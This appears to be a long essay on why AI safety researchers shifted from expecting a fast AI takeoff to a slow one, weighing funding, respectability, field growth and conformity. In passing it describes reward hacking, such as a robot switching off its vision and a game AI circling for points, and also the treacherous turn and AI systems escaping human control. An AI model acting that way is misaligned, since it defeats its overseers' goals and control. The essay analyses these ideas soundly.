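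For example, Yudkowsky said that forecasters working for a funder had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* replied that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress. Cotra's 2020 report expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while forecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy welcomed disagreement only when it pointed towards longer timelines and lower risk. He added that it had run a contest for essays challenging its views and had given all the prize money to essays pointing that way.

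This answer makes his theory hard to test. If forecasters are flattering a funder whether they agree or disagree with it, almost any forecast would fit the theory. The theory could still be right about some grantees, but the forecasters are poor evidence for it.

### From timelines to takeoff

A funder may expect AI to arrive late and still think takeoff will be fast, so the dispute over Cotra's date has little bearing on the gradual view. The estimate of ruin is more relevant, because people usually think a fast takeoff more dangerous. The chance of a fast takeoff that ends in ruin can't be greater than the total chance of ruin, so

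P(fast) ≤ P(ruin) / P(ruin | fast).

Someone who puts the total chance of ruin at 10% can give fast takeoff a probability of at most 11% if they think it would end in ruin 90% of the time. If they think it would end in ruin only 30% of the time, the limit rises to 33%, which is Christiano's own figure for fast takeoff. Open Philanthropy's supposed 10% is therefore compatible with taking fast takeoff quite seriously.

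Shlegeris's defence of the funder is weaker when applied to takeoff speed. If staff focused on the scenarios they could influence most, they might have prepared for slow takeoff because it leaves more time to act, even if they thought fast takeoff was just as likely.

Open Philanthropy's preference for work that would be useful in many scenarios could have had a similar effect. Theoretical work that researchers must finish before a sudden jump is most valuable if the jump happens, while a study of how today's systems fail may help whether progress is sudden or gradual. Researchers who saw which projects Open Philanthropy funded could easily have concluded that it expected gradual progress, when it was only hedging.

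### Funding people who already agreed

A funder can change the average opinion in a field by helping one group grow faster than another. According to Karnofsky's *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy had designed its decision-making process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. The technical advisers Karnofsky consulted most about AI were close friends. He acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample of researchers, and worried that he might be in an "echo chamber".

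By the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy had committed $35.6 million to OpenAI and the Berkeley centre, more than eight times as much as to MIRI. It explicitly preferred safety research with close links to current machine learning. If researchers of that kind were more likely to expect a slow takeoff, this preference could have made that view more common even if nobody considered takeoff when awarding grants. Suppose a field has ten theorists, two of whom expect a slow takeoff, and ten machine-learning researchers, six of whom do. If funding triples the second group and leaves the first unchanged, the share expecting a slow takeoff rises from 40% to 50%.

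The weak point in this argument is its assumption that machine-learning researchers were more gradualist, because the survey evidence for that is poor. The clearest case of Open Philanthropy funding research that favoured gradual progress is AI Impacts, which received very little money. *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* records a grant of $32,000, and Open Philanthropy later gave another $100,000 over two years. Together the two grants were less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI between 2016 and 2019, and the second went through MIRI. AI Impacts had also begun studying technological jumps before it received either grant.

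Funders' choices probably affected which kinds of research grew. In 2021, for example, the Berkeley centre received another $11,955,246 over five years, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that helped to create Open Philanthropy. But there is no sign that applicants' views on takeoff decided who got funding.

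### Grantees adjusting their views

The evidence that grantees changed their views to please Open Philanthropy is mostly recollections. Yudkowsky remembers its staff telling him which premises MIRI should address. Shah remembers an employee refusing to reveal a view, which suggests that at least one person there took the danger of influencing researchers seriously. But this discretion could have only a limited effect because Open Philanthropy published long reports on the same subjects, and Shah accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway.

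MIRI kept defending its own view of takeoff even after Open Philanthropy agreed to provide about half of its budget, and Yudkowsky defended it at length in a debate with Christiano in 2021. But MIRI is an unusual grantee because it has a famous founder and other donors. A junior researcher whose salary depended on the renewal of a single grant would have had much more reason to avoid an unpopular opinion.

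On takeoff, grantees would also have had to guess what the funder wanted to hear. Open Philanthropy had written that it considered the speed highly uncertain, though grantees who knew that Christiano advised it might have guessed that it favoured his view. A good test would compare the views of successful applicants with those of narrowly rejected ones, before and after the decision. Nobody appears to have done this, so there is little basis for saying how often grantees adjusted their views to suit the funder.

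### Setting the agenda

There is better evidence that the funder's reports influenced what people discussed. Daniel Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on timelines and thought all discussion of the subject should begin with it. But he didn't adopt its conclusion. When he replaced the numbers in her spreadsheet with ones he considered more accurate, he got a median of about 2030, some 20 years earlier than hers. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people were choosing numbers to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but recalled that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

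People who adopted the published number may have been misled about what those close to Open Philanthropy believed. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, recalled in reply to Yudkowsky that people close to the organisation generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report. Someone else described a confidential talk in 2018 in which two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but did not want this known. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

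Cotra's report could also have influenced how people pictured takeoff, because it defined transformative AI as AI capable of raising world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. At those rates world output doubles in 2.6 to 3.8 years, so anyone using her definition was already imagining something like the first stage of Christiano's slow takeoff. The definition directs attention to a period of rapid growth rather than to a single system escaping human control, although it allows for a one-year doubling soon after growth reaches 20–30%.

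But the same approach could lead to a different view of takeoff. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, which Open Philanthropy also published, predicted a fairly fast takeoff. Someone who helped build its model recalls that the basic argument was in place by December 2021.

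## Did it spread because it made the research practical and respectable?

If AI improves gradually, safety researchers can experiment on today's models and expect the results to apply, at least roughly, to later, dangerous ones. They can also present the work to other machine-learning researchers without bringing up a superintelligence that appears overnight. Both advantages appeal to people who want to make progress and be taken seriously, and either could have spread the slow-takeoff view further than the arguments for it warranted.

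### Aligning AI built with today's methods

In November 2016 Christiano urged alignment researchers to concentrate on what he called "prosaic" AI. He meant AI that matches human abilities using larger and better-trained versions of existing methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. The word refers to the methods, so a prosaic AI could still be far more capable than people.

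Christiano thought nobody knew how to align such a system. The most likely way to train one was reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good results. This works when results are easy to measure, as in a game, but nobody knew how to reward an AI for doing what people really want. He imagined organisations run entirely by AI systems that maximise profit. These organisations might make cheaper products, but might also manipulate people and influence governments, and in time could become too powerful for their owners or the law to control.

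He argued only that prosaic AI had a reasonable chance of happening, which he put at more than 10%. Even so, he thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, because work on it could start at once and the lessons would probably carry over to other kinds of AI. Prosaic AI was also more likely if powerful AI arrived soon, which was when early safety work would matter most.

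Christiano argued that there is a limit to how much effort researchers waste if they start before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like. Suppose several designs are possible and each needs a completely different alignment method. A researcher who works on the most likely design has some probability *p* of having picked the right one. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make the work at most 1/*p* times as productive, or at most four times if *p* is 25%.

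None of this requires a slow takeoff. Christiano listed surprisingly rapid progress and a large hardware overhang among the things that would make prosaic AI more dangerous. MIRI, which was closely associated with the fast-takeoff view, also had a project on prosaic AI. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* starts from the premise that advanced AI may share many qualities with the machine learning of the time.

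Takeoff speed affects how much researchers can learn from their experiments. Before a sudden takeoff, they may find flaws in the training methods but not the problems that first appear afterward. If advanced AI depends on new methods, today's experiments may be of little use at either speed, although a gradual takeoff would at least give researchers weak versions of the new systems to study.

### How takeoff speed changes the job

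In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect…*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) argued that takeoff speed also determined what safety researchers should see as their job. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the danger would never look much more obvious than it already did, so people who worried about existential risk would do most of the alignment research and should simply try to solve the technical problem.

In a slow takeoff, milder versions of the problem will appear first in commercial products, and companies will pay many people to fix them. Today's safety researchers are then collaborating with a much larger group of future researchers, who may be less cautious or plan less far ahead. To choose a project, today's researchers need to predict what that larger group will neglect, which is partly a question of sociology.

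Shlegeris gave the example of debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He had thought that only people preoccupied with alignment would come up with such schemes. He came to expect developers to use simple versions anyway, since a company with a model that answers questions will naturally use it to help check the next one. On this view, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had mainly worked out the limits of what other people were going to do.

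If takeoff is slow, present-day experiments are therefore more informative but less necessary. Someone who wanted to believe their research was indispensable would have had a reason to prefer the fast-takeoff view.

Even people who expect a slow takeoff may have reason to prepare for a fast one. Suppose a slow takeoff allows 10,000 researcher-years of safety work and a fast one only 1,000, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the total, *N*. One more researcher-year then adds ten times as much benefit in the fast case, because its value is proportional to 1/*N*. If the two cases are equally likely, preparing for the fast one is better unless present-day research is less than a tenth as useful for it as for the slow one. But the research may well be that much less useful if researchers have nothing to test their ideas on.

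The wish to do practical work could push people toward expecting either a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on how much they thought theory could achieve without experiments. Many who moved into safety from machine learning thought theory alone could achieve very little, so they probably found the gradual view more attractive.

### Choosing a scenario without expecting it

A researcher can work on gradual scenarios without thinking them likely. In the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei explained why he was comfortable working on current systems even though they might have little in common with advanced AI. If they had little in common, he would still have done some useful machine-learning research, and safety work would have had to wait anyway. If they were similar, people would have a valuable head start. He added that powerful systems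 would almost certainly have some new problems, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance.

This reasoning doesn't require a forecast of takeoff, but it assumes that researchers could do nothing more useful to prepare for a sudden one. MIRI's theorists would have disputed that assumption.

Other people can easily mistake a decision to work on current models for a belief in slow takeoff. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers expect a slow takeoff, and all 50 experiment on current models. Of the 50 who expect a fast takeoff, 30 do the same because they can't think of a better way to make progress. Anyone who judges the field by its papers will see 80 researchers working as though takeoff will be gradual, and may conclude that 80% expect it to be. Christiano's readers could have made a similar mistake about prosaic AI, since he recommended making it the field's largest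 focus but claimed only that its probability was above 10%.

Choosing to work on gradual scenarios could also lead researchers to expect them. Someone who spends years on these scenarios will think about them in more detail than the alternatives, and people often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vague one. That researcher may also stop hearing objections if their colleagues have made the same choice. The LessWrong reader who assumed continuous takeoff because they had no model of a fast one may have been partway through this change. No researcher seems to have reported changing their mind this way, but people might not notice such a change in themselves.

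Shlegeris described nearly the opposite. He was already mostly persuaded that takeoff would be slow, but his work habits kept him picturing the arrival of advanced AI as though it would be fast. This caused misunderstandings with colleagues who had thought the slow scenario through.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to interest mainstream researchers in AI safety. It came out in June 2016, twenty months before Christiano's essay on takeoff. The paper was about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Christiano and Steinhardt. They proposed five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot.

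| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, if it gets a reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office |

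Each problem came with proposals for experiments. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty measures how much the room differs from its original state, but the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. Even this can fail, because standing still can do harm if the robot is carrying something heavy.

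Researchers could also observe some of these problems in real systems. Amodei described an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game in which it scored points by hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there indefinitely without finishing the race. This was reward hacking, and people didn't have to accept any claims about superintelligence to see that the AI was doing the wrong thing.

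Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside. They cited Bostrom's book as an example of public discussion that had highlighted extreme scenarios, and wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought that doing so could lead to needless speculation, as some critics had complained. They put MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", and contrasted those groups' more philosophical work with their own experiments. But they credited MIRI with studying some of the same issues, and hoped their research would help with both short-term and long-term risks. In the conclusion, they said the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge but still worth preparing for.

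The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could arise at any takeoff speed. A superintelligence that seized control of its own reward, for example, would also be reward hacking. But the list omits the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until nobody can stop it, and which is much harder to study with a cleaning robot. The paper did not argue against a sudden takeoff, but someone who learned about AI safety from its list would not have learned why others expected one.

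### How people received it

In 2016, many AI researchers did not want to discuss advanced AI at all. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI. Researchers there often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues, then described problems of control and transparency that would also apply to advanced AI.

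Amodei told Conn's listeners that the reaction to his paper had been "extremely positive". News stories had presented it as the work of serious engineers rather than as a warning about killer robots. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had said that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought many of Etzioni's doubts had been about vagueness, which the paper removed by posing problems a researcher could sit down and write about. People worried about long-term risk had liked the paper too. Amodei was describing the reception of his own work, but other coverage was similar. MIT Technology Review reported that Google was trying to find a "middle way" when some experts thought speculation about superintelligence was harming the field.

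The paper also had a lasting influence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical research agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original paper's list of problems as commonly cited. But it also compares three of those problems with real cases and finds difficulties that such frameworks don't adequately address. Critics could now object that the agenda was too far from everyday harms instead of calling it science fiction.

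Amodei and colleagues won over sceptics without discussing superintelligence, and their warm reception is good evidence that leaving it out made safety research more respectable. It is much weaker evidence that the slow-takeoff view did, because they took no position on takeoff speed. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would hardly have reassured the researchers at the White House symposia, so a safety researcher who only wanted their approval would have done better not to discuss takeoff speed at all.

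### Did people say something different in private?

Amodei was open about deliberately addressing machine-learning researchers in their own terms. Doing so need not change what a speaker believes. He told Wiblin that many of these researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, or worried that discussing it would encourage such fears. He advised safety researchers not to make "every other word" AGI, and said his "explicit strategy" was to find problems with both short-term and long-term versions.

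He also had a scientific reason for this. Nobody had built human-level AI, so nobody could experiment on it, and he looked for similar problems in existing systems. The paper would have been much the same whether its examples were chosen for this reason or to reassure sceptics, so we can't tell from its contents which reason mattered more.

A better test is whether Amodei said something different to people who already took the danger seriously. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he said he could see no reason in principle why advanced AI couldn't destroy humanity. That is blunter than anything in the paper's discussion of larger accidents. But he rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that this was the likely outcome. He preferred to talk about "AGI" rather than "superintelligence" because nobody knew whether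 a machine would "rocket past human level". He guessed, with huge uncertainty, that machines could make things happen "pretty fast".

The emphasis had changed, but Amodei had already told Conn, on a public podcast, that the world might eventually face extreme scenarios and that his disagreement with the safety community was "more tactical". *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a one-to-one discussion, records him taking a similar position. He said that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, and that the risk would be much higher if larger versions of existing systems were enough to produce advanced AI soon. He was evidently not hiding a firm belief in fast takeoff from his academic readers, but he was not confident that takeoff would be slow either, although his best-known paper could give that impression.

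The contrast between private and public statements is sharper at OpenAI. In December 2015 Scott Alexander published an essay questioning whether AI research should be open, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sent it to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Internal Tech Emails reproduces a January 2016 reply by Ilya Sutskever, another founder, who wrote that the essay was about a "hard takeoff scenario". He argued that if one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI.

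The public learned of this only in 2024, when OpenAI released the emails during Musk's lawsuit against it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Meanwhile, Sutskever had given detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*, which set such scenarios aside. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* describes him as clearly concerned about a hard takeoff. This overstates the email a little, because he was summarising someone else's argument and began every statement about a hard takeoff with "if". Still, OpenAI's leaders were privately considering a fast takeoff when they decided how much to publish.

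Two people are too few to show how common such differences were. Karnofsky and Christiano, both influential, wrote publicly that sudden progress was possible, so they weren't hiding their views. But DeepMind's guidance on discussing existential risk would have kept some opinions out of public view.

Companies later became stricter about what researchers could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, an online publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour, and researchers avoided projects that they might not be able to publish. But Transformer's article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, dates this change to around 2022, which is too late to explain why the gradual view had spread by 2019.

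There is even less evidence about advice to governments. Conn's account of the White House symposia shows that anyone who raised superintelligence there would have faced an unreceptive audience. No safety researcher seems to have admitted, in a published document or testimony, to leaving out a sudden takeoff to persuade officials. Some may well have done so, but nobody can say how many, or whether any of them came to believe the milder version they gave officials.

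### Respectable to whom?

If academic approval had been a strong motive, we would expect safety researchers to have tried hard to publish and work where academics would notice, and some did. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field that still had no independent conference but regularly held workshops at the main AI conferences.

Many other safety researchers responded to academics' suspicion by setting up their own training programmes and publishing much of their work on LessWrong and a related forum. David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and another researcher compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety researchers outside universities do not seem to have been desperate for academic approval. When Krueger asked them why they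 didn't publish at machine-learning conferences, they tended to answer that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

Academic studies of the community also suggest that members cared more about one another's opinions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, so that the same network recruits people, produces the research and spreads its ideas to companies and governments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two of their points, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that it risks becoming an intellectual monoculture.

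Such a network could spread any view that its respected members held, including a belief in fast takeoff. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group and reads *Superintelligence* before going to work on language models. Talk of a sudden leap would have been respectable in that group. It mainly hurt people who also needed the approval of sceptical machine-learning colleagues, as Amodei did at Google.

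Presenting AI safety as respectable research probably influenced newcomers more than the people who first presented it that way. Amodei knew the arguments for a sudden takeoff and chose to write about something else. A machine-learning student who started with *Concrete Problems* might have worked on safety for years before encountering those arguments, and would have had no belief in a fast takeoff to give up.

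## Did people change their minds, or did different people join?

Newcomers who had never expected a fast takeoff could have shifted the field's average view without anyone changing their mind. The arguments for a slow takeoff may also have persuaded people already in the field.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people work on AI safety in 2015, and 70 of them expect a fast takeoff. By 2022, 20 have left, 14 of whom expected a fast takeoff, the same proportion as in the whole group. Of the 80 who stayed, 56 expected a fast takeoff in 2015 and 40 still do. Another 320 people have joined, and 64 of them expect one.

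| Group | People | Expect a fast takeoff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 2015 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Stayed until 2022 | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Joined by 2022 | 320 | 64 | 20% |
| Everyone in 2022 | 400 | 104 | 26% |

The share fell by 44 percentage points, from 70% to 26%. People changing their minds account for 20 of those points, because the share among those who stayed fell from 70% to 50%. Newcomers account for the other 24, because including them lowers the overall share from 50% to 26%.

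This split depends on counting the changed minds first. If none of the 80 had changed their minds, the share in 2022 would have been (56 + 64)/400 = 30%, so counting the newcomers first attributes 40 points to them and only 4 to changed minds. The 20-point figure measures how far the experienced researchers moved, which matters to someone asking whether the arguments were persuasive, while the 4-point figure measures how little their movement changed the field as a whole.

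### How quickly the field grew

Stephen McAleese collected earlier estimates of the field's size in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), then made his own by listing organisations and estimating how many full-time researchers each had. The figures for 2015 and 2018 below are recollections from people who were there. The 2015 figure comes from a reader of McAleese's later post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), and the 2018 figure comes from the researcher Lawrence Chan's *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* (2024).

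| Year | Estimate | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | at most 30 | People researching existential risk from AI |
| 2017 | about 30 | Technical researchers |
| 2018 | about 20 | Full-time safety researchers |
| 2020 | about 50 | Full-time technical researchers |
| 2021 | under 100 | Full-time technical researchers |
| 2022 | 100 to 300 | Full-time technical researchers |
| 2022 | 55 to 100 | Full-time non-technical researchers |

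McAleese had originally put the 2015 figure at about 50, but had assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, and so counted DeepMind's 30 safety researchers of 2025 from the company's founding in 2010. McAleese agreed with the reader that 50 was too high. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. About 450 of the 2,000 or so "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement were working on AI safety in 2021, though that presumably includes many people who weren't full-time researchers.

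Most of the people with a view on takeoff in 2022 had not been in the field in 2015. If the field grew from 30 researchers to 300 over that period, the original group made up at most 10% of the later one. Even if all 30 had stayed and switched from fast to slow takeoff, they would have raised the share of researchers expecting a slow takeoff in 2022 by only 10 percentage points.

But much of the shift came before most of the growth. Adamczewski was already describing it in May 2019, when the field probably still had fewer than 50 technical researchers. Suppose the field grew from 30 to 50 by 2020 and nobody left. If the original 30 kept the views of the invented group (70% expecting a fast takeoff) and the 20 newcomers had those of the invented newcomers (20%), half the field would have expected a fast takeoff (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%). Newcomers alone could have turned a clear majority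 into an even split, but a larger change would have required some of the original researchers to change their minds or leave.

### How people came in

According to Transformer, many of the most prominent AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to join the field. Others came through effective altruism. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a first-person account by someone who learned about the subject from a local group in Finland, online reading, a virtual conference and an introductory course run from Cambridge, but came away unpersuaded. Many researchers took more than one route, and nobody appears to have counted how many took each.

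People also entered the field through universities. McAleese's 2025 list has 34 technical organisations that started between 2016 and 2022, and 14 of them are university research groups or centres. DeepMind and OpenAI were influential but had only about ten safety researchers each in the 2022 count. Of the 34 organisations, 26 started in 2020 or later, and anyone who joined one of these could have read "Takeoff Speeds" before forming a view on takeoff speed.

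People's route into the field did not determine what they believed about takeoff. Those who started with Yudkowsky's essays presumably met the case for fast takeoff first. But Chan also believed in a fast takeoff when starting a PhD in 2018, and technical training in general seems to have had little effect. Steven Byrnes, whose work began in 2021 according to McAleese's list, still defends a version of the older, fast-takeoff view.

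### Who left or went quiet

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that MIRI's technical research and the Future of Humanity Institute both ended in 2024, too late to explain what people thought in 2022. But the field's growth could reduce MIRI's weight in the average opinion even if MIRI stayed the same size. If it had about ten technical researchers throughout, as McAleese's list assumes, it made up a third of a field of 30 in 2015 and about 3% of a field of 300 in 2022. Its long delay in answering Christiano probably further reduced its influence on newcomers.

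Nobody seems to have recorded the views of those who left the field, so their departures can be mistaken for changed minds. In the invented example, the 20 who left had the same mix of views as everyone else. If all 20 had instead expected a fast takeoff, only 50 of the 80 who stayed (62.5%) would have expected one at the start. Changed minds would then explain 12.5 points of the fall to 50%, and departures would explain the other 7.5.

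### Recorded changes of mind

Chan's account is unusually clear about what changed and why. In 2018 Chan believed "pretty strongly" in the kind of fast takeoff MIRI described, and would have given less than a 30% chance that the economy would double over a four-year period. Chan also thought that human-level AI would require many key insights about intelligence. That made it seem distant, with a median date of 2050–60. It also made a fast takeoff seem more likely, presumably because progress could jump when someone found the last insight.

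Chan had heard the argument for scaling from people at OpenAI but didn't believe it. Chan began to have some doubts about that position in 2018, after OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 using large networks and no clever techniques. In 2019, GPT-2 convinced Chan that larger models would keep improving. By 2024, Chan expected human-level AI by 2035, with somewhat incremental progress and valuable systems along the way. Chan had come to think that human-level AI required fewer new insights, and so expected it sooner and with a slower takeoff.

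Someone replied that this list of changes could almost serve as a summary of how the average person in the Bay Area working to reduce existential risk had changed their mind. Chan agreed that this was at least roughly right. If so, many people did change their minds. Clarke's survey also suggests this, since 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario. But people who live near one another, see the same results and discuss them together don't form their views independently.

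In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere described moving away from arguments he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019. He thought many of them started from an idealised reasoner, or from an imagined, much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules. He doubted that the treacherous turn or rapid self-improvement would apply by default to AI built with deep learning, and thought long-run dangers might first appear in limited, less harmful forms. Sempere did not give a probability for a fast takeoff, but his reasons are close to the gradualists'.

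### People who had never agreed

Newcomers who say they never held the older view are harder to find, probably because people rarely write about beliefs they didn't have. The LessWrong reader who assumed continuous takeoff because they had no model of a fast one may be an example. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance in 2025 expected a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He imagines them asking one another, "lol, can you believe that some people used to believe that?" He is teasing people he disagrees with, but the joke works only if most of them see fast takeoff as a mistake that other people used to make.

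Some influential gradualists had neither joined the field late nor changed their minds. Katja Grace recalled in the talk *Will AI end everything* that on her first day in America, in 2008, Anna Salamon urged her to stop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't convinced and said she would think about it. By 2014 she and Christiano were publicly questioning parts of the older view.

A commenter on Adamczewski's summary thought the boundary of the group had moved. The commenter wrote that some people in 2010 surely believed the main danger was bad people using AI, but that by 2019 such people were "inside the fence more than before". Suppose the field has ten members, seven of whom expect a fast takeoff, and then expands to include ten outside critics, only one of whom does. The share expecting a fast takeoff falls from 70% to 40%, although all twenty had been thinking about AI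 for years and none has changed their mind.

### Do new arguments count against the old ones?

In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, someone argued that researchers would have kept using the old arguments that AI is dangerous, perhaps with refinements, if those arguments had been sound. Another participant thought that much of the shift came from different people writing about AI. The first replied that this was still evidence against the old arguments, because newcomers would have repeated them if they had found them convincing.

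The reply is only partly right. Newcomers may not have read the old arguments, and may have had other reasons to write about something new. One participant said that theoretical work puts off many recent graduates, and that well-funded organisations had an incentive to show tangible progress. A new argument can also be compatible with an old one. For example, researchers began to worry that a trained system might acquire goals different from the ones its training rewarded. Bostrom had not discussed this problem in *Superintelligence*, but it doesn't weaken his argument.

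Suppose only half of newcomers have read the old case, and those who have would repeat it 40% of the time if it is sound and 20% if it isn't. A newcomer then has an 80% chance of writing about something else if the case is sound and a 90% chance if it isn't. Seeing one do so multiplies the odds that the case is sound by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Many such newcomers would be strong evidence against the case if they chose their subjects independently, but much weaker evidence if they were all responding to the same jobs and reading lists.

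### Selection on both sides

Sempere worried mainly about who stays to assess the arguments. A small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and no comparable group had spent as long looking for flaws in it. Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who said that someone whose first reaction is that the idea is nonsense will probably go and do something else. The forecaster's examples included neuroscientists who doubt that larger models will be enough and machine-learning engineers who find progress "more plodding than extraordinary". Their objections might sound weak in conversation but could become much stronger with years of work.

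The filter Sempere described for estimates of risk could also have produced the early majority for fast takeoff. Suppose 1,000 people hear that AI is dangerous because it may suddenly leap past human ability. 100 of them find the leap plausible, and 20 of those join the field. Of the other 900, nine join. Then 20 of the field's 29 members (69%) expect a fast takeoff, although 90% of the people who heard the argument rejected it.

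Now suppose writers explain why AI could be dangerous without a leap, and 90 of the 900 join instead of nine. The share expecting a fast takeoff falls to 20/110, or 18%, though again nobody has changed their mind about takeoff. The field's views are also now closer to those of everyone who heard the argument. Something similar may have happened in reality, since most attendees of the 2012 conferences on general intelligence had not expected the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky described.

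Recruitment may have strengthened the early filter. Sempere had attended a rationality camp run until 2019 by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that taught reasoning skills. He quotes a CFAR co-founder who said its workshops aimed, usually covertly, to make people afraid of AI risk "in a very particular way" and possibly to recruit them to projects like MIRI's. This is a harsh judgement from someone who had left, and Sempere did not expect his own experience to generalise. An instructor told him that the camp had since separated from CFAR and tried to correct such problems. But Sempere thought that taking people out of their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false, and he noticed that moving to the Bay Area often raised people's estimates of AI risk.

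Later recruitment could have favoured gradualists in a similar way, because jobs running experiments on current models appeal more to people who expect gradual progress. Hiring through friends can also reinforce whichever view is already common. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

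## Did researchers defer and conform instead of being persuaded?

A researcher can come to expect a slow takeoff without weighing the case for it. Researchers defer when they adopt a view because someone they trust holds it, without checking the reasons. For example, a newcomer might expect a slow takeoff just because Christiano does. Researchers conform when they adopt or voice a view because agreeing would bring rewards or disagreeing would hurt them. A newcomer who expects a sudden jump might never mention it at work for the same reasons. Deference is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, but a hundred people who defer to Christiano provide no evidence beyond his own opinion.

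### Ngo's charge

In 2026 Richard Ngo began publishing a five-part history of AI alignment. He argues that the field once treated alignment as a hard scientific problem, then gradually settled for improving existing systems and gaining technological and political power. He admires early LessWrong writers for taking simple ideas about advanced AI seriously and building on them. He thinks the field gave up this clarity as it grew, first by courting prestigious people and later by adopting concepts that suited mainstream machine learning. He announced one post on the downsides of recruiting machine-learning researchers and another on the fear that kept people from speaking out, especially at OpenAI.

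Ngo compares academics' first reaction to the idea of human-level AI to an immune response. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, said that worrying about its dangers was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there thought the company's mission of building such AI was eccentric. Open Philanthropy and others nevertheless pushed safety researchers to engage with machine learning on its own terms. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo calls this a significant mistake and says he shared in it.

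Adopting machine learning's terms didn't guarantee acceptance either. Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann wrote a paper explaining the alignment problem in terms of deep learning. The reviewers liked it, but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". A researcher who saw this would have had a reason to leave their more speculative ideas, particularly a sudden takeoff, out of their own papers.

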